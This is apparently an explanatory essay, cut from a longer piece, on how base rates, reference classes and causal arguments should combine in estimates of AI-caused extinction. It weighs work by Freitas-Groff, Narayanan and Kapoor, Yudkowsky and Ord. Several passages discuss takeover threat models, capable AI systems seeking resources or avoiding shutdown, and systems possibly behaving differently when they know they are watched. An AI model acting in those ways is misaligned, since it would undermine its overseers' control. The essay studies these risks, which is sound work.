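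The most famous problem still open after the Riemann proof is P versus NP, which asks whether a computer can quickly solve every problem whose solutions it can quickly check. Mowshowitz reports that within a week of the proof, the price of a bet that someone would settle P versus NP before 2028 rose from 5% to more than 50%. He calls this an overreaction, though he also thinks 5% was too low. By Bayes' rule, going from 5% to 50% requires the Riemann proof to be 19 times as probable if P versus NP will be settled by then as if it won't.

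The prices were also hard to reconcile. Traders put the chance of a verified solution within 37 days at 16%. If the daily chance stayed constant, the chance of a solution before 2028 would be about 85%. Traders who believed both prices must have thought a solution was much more likely in the next few weeks than in any later period of the same length.

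## How arguments about AI catastrophe should weigh base rates and mechanisms

The superforecasters and experts who underestimated AI's progress in the 2022 tournament also estimated the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100. According to *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, the median estimate was 0.38% among superforecasters and 3% among AI experts. A quarter of the experts gave at least 12%, and another quarter gave 0.25% or less. The participants spent months trying to persuade each other, with a financial incentive to succeed, but few changed their minds.

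Waiting until 2100 will do little to show which forecast is better. Nobody would be left to score the forecasts after an extinction, and survival would favor the 0.38% forecast over the 3% one by a likelihood ratio of only 0.9962/0.97, or about 1.03. The estimates are therefore only as good as the arguments behind them, and people in this debate rely heavily on four.

### Past warnings about technology were mostly wrong

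Skeptics often argue like this:

1. People have predicted disaster from many new technologies and trends.
2. Nearly all of those predictions were wrong.
3. The warnings about AI are predictions of the same kind.
4. So the warnings about AI are probably wrong too.

The second premise usually rests on a few examples, such as overpopulation, global cooling or coffee. Scott Alexander objected in 2024 that it is just as easy to list dangers people took too lightly, including tobacco, leaded gasoline and OxyContin. To get a base rate, someone would have to collect warnings without checking how they turned out, then count how many came true. Alexander doubts that anyone has done this.

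Even the coffee example is doubtful. Kings feared that coffeehouses would breed revolution, and Alexander notes that people who met in them did help organize the Glorious Revolution and the French Revolution. He also admits to having liked an equally weak argument from the other side, in which the computer scientist Stuart Russell points out that the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed nuclear chain reactions less than a day before Leo Szilard worked out how to produce one. The story is evidence that experts can be wrong about what is impossible, but it is almost no help in estimating how often they are wrong.

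A proper count might not reassure anyone either. If nine out of ten such warnings were false, a 10% chance of extinction would still be alarming. The skeptic's best reply is that the warnings that came true concerned much smaller harms. No technology has wiped out humanity, though many have killed people. This is a better argument because it doesn't depend on which examples someone remembers, but it leaves open the question of how low a risk it implies.

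### What a record with no extinctions implies

A standard way to estimate the rate of something that has never happened is to start with a *prior*, a guess about the rate made before looking at the record. A Beta(a, b) prior works as though we had already seen a extinctions and b survivals. After n dangerous-looking inventions and no extinctions, the estimated risk from the next one is

a / (a + b + n).

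Freitas-Groff (2023), in *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover*, used a Beta(0.5, 0.5) prior, a common choice for assuming very little. The formula then becomes 0.5/(n + 1). From a list of historic inventions, Freitas-Groff picked those that might have seemed capable of ending humanity. Grouping them into about 10 broad categories gives a risk of 4.5%, while counting about 80 inventions separately gives 0.6%.

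| Inventions without an extinction | Estimate with Beta(0.5, 0.5) | Estimate with Beta(0.01, 0.99) | Highest risk that leaves a 1% chance of no extinctions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 4.5% | 0.09% | 37% |
| 80 | 0.6% | 0.01% | 5.6% |

The prior matters at least as much as the record. Before any data, Beta(0.5, 0.5) puts the risk from each invention at 50%, which few people would believe. Beta(0.01, 0.99) starts at 1%, and its estimates are 50 times lower. Freitas-Groff suggests treating the Beta(0.5, 0.5) estimates as a rough upper bound, because they leave out other evidence, such as humanity's survival for hundreds of thousands of years.

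Another problem is that no one can observe their own extinction. If an earlier invention had killed everybody, nobody would be counting inventions now. Some people conclude that our survival is no evidence of safety, because survivors would see no past extinction whatever the risk was.

This seems too strong. Suppose a man has a gun that is equally likely to be empty or to have one bullet in its six chambers. Ten times, he spins the cylinder, fires at himself, and is unharmed. If the gun were loaded, his chance of surviving would have been (5/6)^10, or 16%, so by Bayes' rule the chance that it is loaded falls from 50% to 14%. It would be odd for him to stay at 50% on the grounds that he couldn't have asked the question if he were dead. But philosophers disagree about such cases, so it is safer to look for evidence that doesn't depend on who is right.

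Smaller disasters provide some evidence about the risk of extinction. No invention has killed a tenth of humanity, and if one had, many survivors could have recorded it. With 80 inventions and the same prior, the risk of a disaster on that scale is about 0.6% per invention. The risk of extinction should be lower, unless disasters that large usually kill everyone.

All of this assumes that the next invention will resemble the previous ones. No invention in the record could make plans of its own, and the people who worry most about AI think this ability is what makes it dangerous.

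### More capable species have displaced others

The second argument uses a different part of the record. When humans spread around the world, they took land and resources that other animals needed, and many species died out. A superhuman AI would be to humans roughly what humans were to other animals, so humans might lose control of their future or die out.

About half of all species of megafauna (very large animals, such as mammoths) disappeared after humans arrived. But humans are only one species, and Freitas-Groff points out that the other great apes are also intelligent and have apparently caused no extinctions. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith, whom Freitas-Groff quotes, similarly notes that chimpanzees are much more intelligent than mice but never controlled the fate of mice.

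Averaging over more species lowers the estimate. The share of megafauna species that died out is 50% for humans alone, 6.25% when averaged over the eight species of great ape, and 0.11% when averaged over 450 primates. It is hard to say which number applies to AI. If extinctions require intelligence above some threshold that only humans have passed, the other apes are irrelevant and 50% is the right figure. If most intelligent species are harmless for reasons that would also apply to AI, the lower figures are better.

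The causes may differ too. Humans hunted animals and brought diseases with them, and a machine might do neither. Freitas-Groff replies that hunting is one way for a species to use its surroundings without regard for other species, and that an AI could do so by other means. A better objection is that people will design the AI and so have some influence over its goals, which mammoths never had over humans.

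Humans also wiped out a larger share of megafauna where they arrived suddenly, an estimated 62% to 80% in the Americas and Australia, compared with 11% to 26% in Africa and Eurasia. Freitas-Groff sees a parallel with the fear that AI will improve too fast for people to adapt. Differences in climate or in the animals themselves could also explain the gap, so the comparison is suggestive at best. Still, it gives a reason to think that the speed of AI progress matters as well as its eventual level.

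### Why the priors run from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6

Freitas-Groff surveyed these and other reference classes and concluded that a reasonable prior for AI-caused extinction by 2070 could be anywhere from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The table shows the estimated risk over 50 years from four of the classes. The means give more weight to the estimates Freitas-Groff found more plausible.

| Reference class | Highest estimate | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean |
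|---|---|---|---|
| Arrival of a more capable species | 67% | 6.7% | 0.52% |
| Earlier inventions that looked threatening | 6.3% | 3.9% | 2.8% |
| Serious defects in products such as cars and drugs | 58.5% | 2.3% | 0.06% |
| Known extinction threats, such as asteroids and bioweapons | 0.056% | 0.005% | 0.0004% |

The risk estimate depends heavily on the choice of class. Using the arithmetic mean, treating AI as a new species gives a risk more than 1,000 times as high as treating it like an asteroid or a bioweapon. Neither comparison fits AI closely. An asteroid has no goals and can't respond to our defenses, which suggests that AI is more dangerous. But astronomers have plenty of physical evidence about asteroids, while the danger from AI is more speculative.

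The definition of the class can matter almost as much. The 67% in the first row is the share of megafauna *genera* (groups of related species) that died out, while the share of species is 50%. Dividing 67% by the four genera of great apes gives 16.8%, or about 1 in 6.

The least obvious choice is how to average. Across all the classes, the arithmetic mean is 3.75%, more than 100 times the geometric mean of 0.03%, which Freitas-Groff calculates from the odds. For example, the arithmetic mean of 10% and 0.001% is about 5%, because the low estimate adds almost nothing to the sum. Their geometric mean is about 0.1%, which is 100 times smaller than the high estimate and 100 times larger than the low one.

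Whether to use the arithmetic or geometric mean depends on why the estimates differ. If one of the two reference classes is correct and we think each is equally likely to be, the rules of probability require the arithmetic mean. If both estimates are noisy measurements of the same risk, the geometric mean may be better. Comparing AI to an asteroid and comparing it to a new species seem to reflect two different theories of what AI is, which favors the arithmetic mean and so a prior of a few percent.

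Freitas-Groff draws two conclusions that hold under most of these choices. The first is that a risk of several percent is compatible with the record, but a risk above 50% requires relying on one very specific comparison, the effect of humans on megafauna. The second is that AI seems much more likely to take control of resources than to kill everyone, with estimates of its share of those resources ranging from 5% to 60%. This second conclusion is harder to interpret because some of the estimates are based on how much of the economy machines could automate, and machines can do most of the work in a factory without controlling what it makes.

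### No class fits, so the numbers should not guide policy

Narayanan and Kapoor would reject this attempt to estimate the probability of AI catastrophe. They believe a government that restricts people's freedom owes them reasons they could accept. They argue that a forecaster can justify a probability to a skeptic only by using the record of similar events, deriving the number from a reliable theory, or pointing to a good track record of predictions. If none of these works for human extinction from AI, governments shouldn't base policy on such estimates.

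Narayanan and Kapoor say that the extinction of megafauna is not evidence about whether anyone will build a superintelligent AI or lose control of it. They also contrast AI with asteroids. Astronomers have observed thousands of small impacts, and physics lets them extrapolate to large ones that nobody has seen. No comparable law connects small AI accidents with large ones. Freitas-Groff tried this extrapolation on a database of AI incidents, but none of the distributions fitted the data. Forecasters' track records don't help either, because skill at forecasting ordinary events may not carry over to forecasting extinction.

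They also suspect that the published estimates are too high, because people who believe AI will change the world are more likely to become AI researchers, and people who worry about extinction are more likely to take up forecasting. This is plausible, but in the same tournament both groups underestimated AI on the questions that have since been settled. Those misses don't refute the suspicion, since a forecaster who worries too much about AI's effects can still underestimate its abilities, but they do show that we can't assume all the errors are in the same direction.

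The main objection is that governments have to choose anyway. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023) compares AI with the space shuttle *Challenger*, which NASA launched in 1986 against the advice of engineers who feared that a seal would fail in the cold. The engineers had no large statistical trials to rely on, but NASA still had to choose between launching and waiting. Similarly, a government that rejects a precaution is acting as if the probability of disaster were below the cost/loss threshold, even if it never estimates that probability.

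Narayanan and Kapoor answer that the burden of proof falls on whoever wants to restrict others. They recommend policies that would help even if the risk were negligible. This is a serious argument against restrictions with large downsides, such as a ban on publishing AI models. But they also say that restricting AI development would probably increase the risk of extinction. This forecast is about the same unprecedented event, so it needs the kind of support that they say nobody has.

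Their other worry is that extinction is so bad that even a tiny probability of it could justify almost anything. Philosophers call this *Pascal's mugging*, after a story in which a stranger gets someone's money by promising an astronomically large reward. *Big Bang, Low Bar* replies that the claimed probabilities of an AI disaster are far from tiny. This reply works only if those probabilities have some basis, which Narayanan and Kapoor deny. Freitas-Groff's survey provides a modest basis, though the lowest risk in its range is 1 in 10,000.

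Anyone who uses such a number should check what the forecaster assumed about people's behavior. A forecaster may put the chance of catastrophe at 3% because they expect companies and governments to take precautions. Citing the 3% as a reason to take none would then be a mistake, like canceling an asteroid-deflection program because it makes a strike unlikely.

### The mechanism makes the record irrelevant

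Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has warned for decades that advanced AI could be catastrophic, rejects the record for a different reason. In *"Outside View!" as Conversation-Halter*, he accepts that the outside view works for homework. He imagines a student who planned to finish three assignments about ten days early and finished them a day or two early. The student now promises to finish the next one eight days early and gives reasons why this time will be different. Yudkowsky would ignore those reasons and predict that the student will finish one day early.

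Yudkowsky argues that this works because each new assignment differs from the old ones no more than the old ones differ from each other, and similar causes operate in all of them. An AI that improves itself would differ much more from any past cases we could compare it to. He concludes that we should think directly about what would cause it to behave in one way or another, and be content with "weak, vague predictions".

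His target was partly an argument by the economist Robin Hanson, who compared AI with earlier jumps in growth rates. Animal brains doubled in size every 34 million years. The number of human hunters doubled every 230,000 years, and the number of farmers every 860 years. Since the Industrial Revolution, the economy has come to double about every 15 years. Hanson extrapolated that it would double every one or two weeks in the next era.

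That figure depends on the method. The three jumps shortened the doubling time by factors of roughly 150, 270 and 57, and dividing 15 years by each factor gives 37, 20 and 96 days. Three jumps are a very small sample, and they mix brain size with the size of populations and economies, so Yudkowsky seems right that they deserve less trust than a student's record.

He calls the resulting disputes "reference class tennis". Each side can pick the class that gives the answer it already believed. Hanson groups AI with farming and industry. Another writer groups it with prophecies of a new world, which have supposedly always failed. Yudkowsky says he would choose the origin of life and the change from evolution to human design if he had to pick. Freitas-Groff thinks these comparisons are still useful because they show which one someone must rely on to get a very high or very low risk.

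Hanson replied below the essay that he had never tried to end the discussion, and had spent a lot of time on Yudkowsky's causal arguments. He thought the dispute was about which concepts are reliable. He said "intelligence" and "self-improving" leave out many details, and he wanted to see how well people had predicted things using those concepts before.

This is a fair demand, because a mechanism needs evidence too. We expect the broken leg to keep Professor X at home because people have seen many injuries. The corresponding claim about AI is that a very capable system with almost any goal would try to gain resources and avoid being turned off. As Freitas-Groff notes, if that follows from intelligence itself, it should also be true of intelligent animals. The biological record is therefore a partial test of the claim.

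Yudkowsky's argument also proves less than people sometimes take from it. If the record is irrelevant, we can't take reassurance from the fact that no technology has ever caused extinction. But any reason to expect catastrophe still has to come entirely from the causal argument, and weak, vague predictions can't support a confident estimate such as 90%.

### "Outside view" as a label

Daniel Kokotajlo, a researcher on AI forecasting, thinks the phrase "outside view" has made these disputes worse. In the Center on Long-Term Risk's *Taboo "Outside View"*, he lists things he has heard people call an outside view, including deferring to others, extrapolating a trend, correcting for a suspected bias, and dismissing an idea because it sounds like science fiction. He guesses that only about 20% of uses involve a reference class.

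Kokotajlo objects that the evidence for reference class forecasting then lends credibility to methods that nobody has tested in the same way. Someone who says "on the outside view, AI extinction is unlikely" may have a dataset, or may only feel that the idea is weird. He recommends naming the method instead. He would also use *analogy* for a comparison with a few loosely similar cases, and "reference class" only for a larger set of closely similar cases.

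By that standard, most of the reference classes in this debate are analogies. Calling them analogies wouldn't stop anyone from picking a convenient comparison, and the old phrase still marks a real difference between looking at patterns and looking at causes. But the new name makes it harder to present a comparison with asteroids as the method that won forecasting tournaments.

### Whether "AI is different" can be wrong

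In 2026 a critic charged that the claim "AI is different" had become self-sealing, meaning that no evidence could count against it. In the critic's account, defenders of the claim dismiss the record of other technologies by saying that superintelligence lies outside it, and dismiss obstacles such as slow factories or cautious regulators by saying that a sufficiently intelligent system would find a way around them. Because nobody has specified this system in any detail, defenders can say it differs from today's AI in whatever way suits their argument.

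The critic adds that scholars still argue about what ended slavery and how much the internet added to economic output, despite having extensive records. The critic concludes that deductions about a machine that doesn't exist should be less reliable than explanations of the past.

One reply is that sometimes the new case really does differ from past ones in a specific way. Electricity and telephones did not automate all mental work, but this is little reason to think AI won't, since neither could do mental work at all. Reasoning from concepts may also be the best method available for questions about unprecedented events, such as humans losing control of AI, even if it isn't a good method.

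The charge is correct about some versions of the claim. "A superintelligence could overcome any obstacle" rules nothing out, so no evidence can support it. Other versions can be tested. Someone who said in 2025 that the human record in mathematics would stop applying once AI could do research was predicting that famous problems would soon be solved faster than before. The prediction could have failed, and in 2026 it came true. That result supports the view that AI can make a base rate for *achievements* stop applying, but it has much less bearing on whether AI would escape human control.

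Skeptics can make their position impossible to disprove in the same way. If they treat every new ability as evidence only that AI is a somewhat better tool, no ability could ever convince them that it is something more. Both sides could avoid this problem by saying in advance what they would expect to see if they were wrong.

### Combining a mechanism with a base rate

So far the choice has seemed to be between trusting the record and trusting the causal argument. There is a simple way to use both. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, asked what to believe when a report calculates that some catastrophe has a one-in-a-billion chance. The report really gives the chance of catastrophe *if its argument is sound*. Let X be the catastrophe and A the event that the argument is sound. Then

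P(X) = P(X if A) × P(A) + P(X if not A) × P(not A).

Suppose there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed, and a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe if it is. The chance of catastrophe from a flawed argument is then one in a million. This accounts for almost all of the total risk, which is about 1,000 times the report's figure.

Mistakes are common enough to matter. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all of them were checked as closely as those in top journals. Hospitals give the wrong dose of a drug about 1% to 2% of the time. In a sample of papers from *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal*, roughly 11% of the statistical results contained errors.

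Doubt about an argument pulls an estimate toward what we would believe without the argument, so it raises very low estimates of catastrophe and lowers very high ones. It can also leave an estimate unchanged. *Confidence levels inside and outside an argument* gives the example of Bob, who holds one lottery ticket. The lottery might be rigged, but we have no more reason to think it is rigged for Bob than for anyone else, so his chance stays the same.

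The arguments for AI catastrophe usually give high estimates, so the formula lowers them. Suppose a causal argument implies a 30% risk, the base rate is 0.5%, and the argument has a 20% chance of being sound. If we fall back on the base rate when the argument fails, the result is

0.3 × 0.2 + 0.005 × 0.8 = 0.064, or 6.4%.

| Chance the argument is sound | Risk if it is sound | Risk if it is not | Overall risk |
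|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 30% | 0.5% | 6.4% |
| 1% | 30% | 0.5% | 0.8% |
| 50% | 30% | 0.5% | 15.3% |
| 20% | 10% | 0.5% | 2.4% |
| 20% | 90% | 0.5% | 18.4% |
| 20% | 30% | 0.01% | 6.0% |
| 20% | 30% | 4% | 9.2% |

The last two rows show that raising the base rate 400-fold, from 0.01% to 4%, raises the result only from 6.0% to 9.2%. The choice of reference class therefore matters little to someone who gives the causal argument a 20% chance, but it matters a lot to someone who gives it 1% or less.

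Where do the inputs come from? The base rate of 0.5% is close to the estimate for 80 inventions without an extinction. The other two are judgments, and no dataset provides them. Ord and colleagues suggest breaking down the chance that an argument is sound:

P(A) = P(theory is adequate) × P(model is adequate if the theory is) × P(calculations are correct).

In a physics risk assessment, the calculations can be a large source of error. An AI risk assessment involves little calculation, and most of the doubt is about the theory (for example, that capable systems seek power) and the model (that the systems companies build will be like those in the theory). Someone who gives the theory a 40% chance of being right and the model a 50% chance arrives at a 20% chance that both are right.

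The fallback figure of 0.5% may be too low. If the argument about power-seeking fails, AI might still cause a catastrophe in another way, for example by helping someone make a biological weapon. AI may therefore be more dangerous than the average invention even in the 80% of cases in which the argument is unsound.

The formula also helps explain the disagreement in the tournament. If the risk is 30% when the causal argument is sound and 0.1% otherwise, the experts' 3% corresponds to about a 10% chance that the argument is sound, and the superforecasters' 0.38% to about a 1% chance. The forecasters didn't necessarily reason this way. But they may disagree mostly about whether to believe the causal argument, and if so, better data on past technologies would do little to resolve the dispute.

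The chance that an argument is wrong also limits how low a risk estimate should be. Suppose a skeptic's argument implies a risk of one in a million, but there is a 1% chance that the argument is wrong, in which case the risk would be 3%. The overall risk is then about 0.03%, or 300 times the skeptic's figure. To keep the estimate near one in a million, the skeptic would need to be almost certain of an argument about a technology that does not yet exist.

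### AI as a normal technology

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Narayanan and Kapoor compare AI to electricity and the internet, which changed society greatly but over decades. They also give a causal reason for the comparison. New methods must become products, which people and organizations must then learn to use, and each step takes time. They reject the idea of a sudden takeoff to superintelligence and think people can remain in control without drastic measures.

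Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, explain that "normal" doesn't mean mundane or predictable. *AI is Not Normal Technology* replies that the original essay is popular mainly because people would like it to be true. That may be so, but it isn't evidence that the essay is false.

A more serious problem is that Narayanan and Kapoor describe what they see as the *median* outcome and don't try to assign probabilities to outcomes. They could be right about the median even if there were a 5% chance of catastrophe, just as the median seed investment returns nothing even though a few return a hundred times the stake. Slow adoption also protects less against a system that causes harm from inside the company that built it, before anyone else adopts it.

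They consider the possibility that they are wrong about catastrophic risks, and recommend *resilience*, a society's ability to withstand and recover from shocks. They oppose drastic restrictions because these would do harm if AI turned out to be normal. The precautions they favor have few downsides, so they are worth taking across a wide range of probabilities of catastrophe.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, keep much of this view but take rapid progress more seriously. They call AI transformative and expect its abilities to keep improving quickly. Because many forecasts of explosive progress assume that AI will automate AI research, Kapoor and his colleagues want to measure how close that is, for early warning. They still expect human institutions to set the pace of change. In medicine, for instance, AI may speed up drug discovery while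 clinical trials still take years, so they would look for ways to make the trials faster.

### Which parts of the dispute data can settle

The dispute about extinction meets almost none of the conditions for settling which reference class to use. There are no past cases, the outcome would come too late to be useful, and the process is changing as AI improves. But the arguments include smaller claims that have different implications for the next few years.

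The best example is whether AI speeds up its own development. A fast takeoff requires this, while a slow one is more likely if human researchers remain the bottleneck. In *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026*, published in November 2026, METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, and that most of the speed-up probably came from AI helping with the research.

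Kapoor and colleagues describe a growing gap between such tasks, where success is easy to check, and open-ended ones. When they had AI agents write research papers, expert reviewers clearly rejected the papers. The two findings are compatible, since AI can speed up research a great deal by doing the parts that are easy to check. If AI is a normal technology, the open-ended parts should hold progress back for years, but if the argument for a takeoff is right, AI should learn to do those parts too, and the speed-up should grow.

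Other claims can be tested in similar ways. Historians could count how many of a random sample of old warnings about technology came true. Companies can report how long a new ability takes to affect ordinary work. Researchers can put AI systems in controlled settings and see whether more capable ones more often try to gain resources or avoid being shut down when nobody has told them to. Finding that they do would support one premise of the causal argument, though finding that they don't would be less reassuring if the systems could tell that they were being watched.

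Suppose a result like this is three times as probable if the causal argument is sound as if it is not (an invented ratio). Someone who gave the argument a 20% chance should then raise that to 43%, which moves their estimate of the overall risk from 6.4% to 13%. The opposite result, with a ratio of one third, would lower the overall estimate from 6.4% to 2.8%. These changes are large for a single experiment, and large enough to affect which precautions are worth taking.

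They might not bring the two sides together. The Forecasting Research Institute followed its tournament with an adversarial collaboration, published in 2024, in which people who disagreed about AI risk worked together to find out why. Narayanan and Kapoor report that it traced many of the disagreements to differences in worldview that go beyond AI. People with different worldviews can accept the same evidence and end up further apart. Someone who gave the causal argument only a 1% chance should raise their estimate of the overall risk from 0.8% to 1.4% after the same bad result. Both people followed Bayes' rule, but the gap between them grew from about 6 percentage points to about 12.
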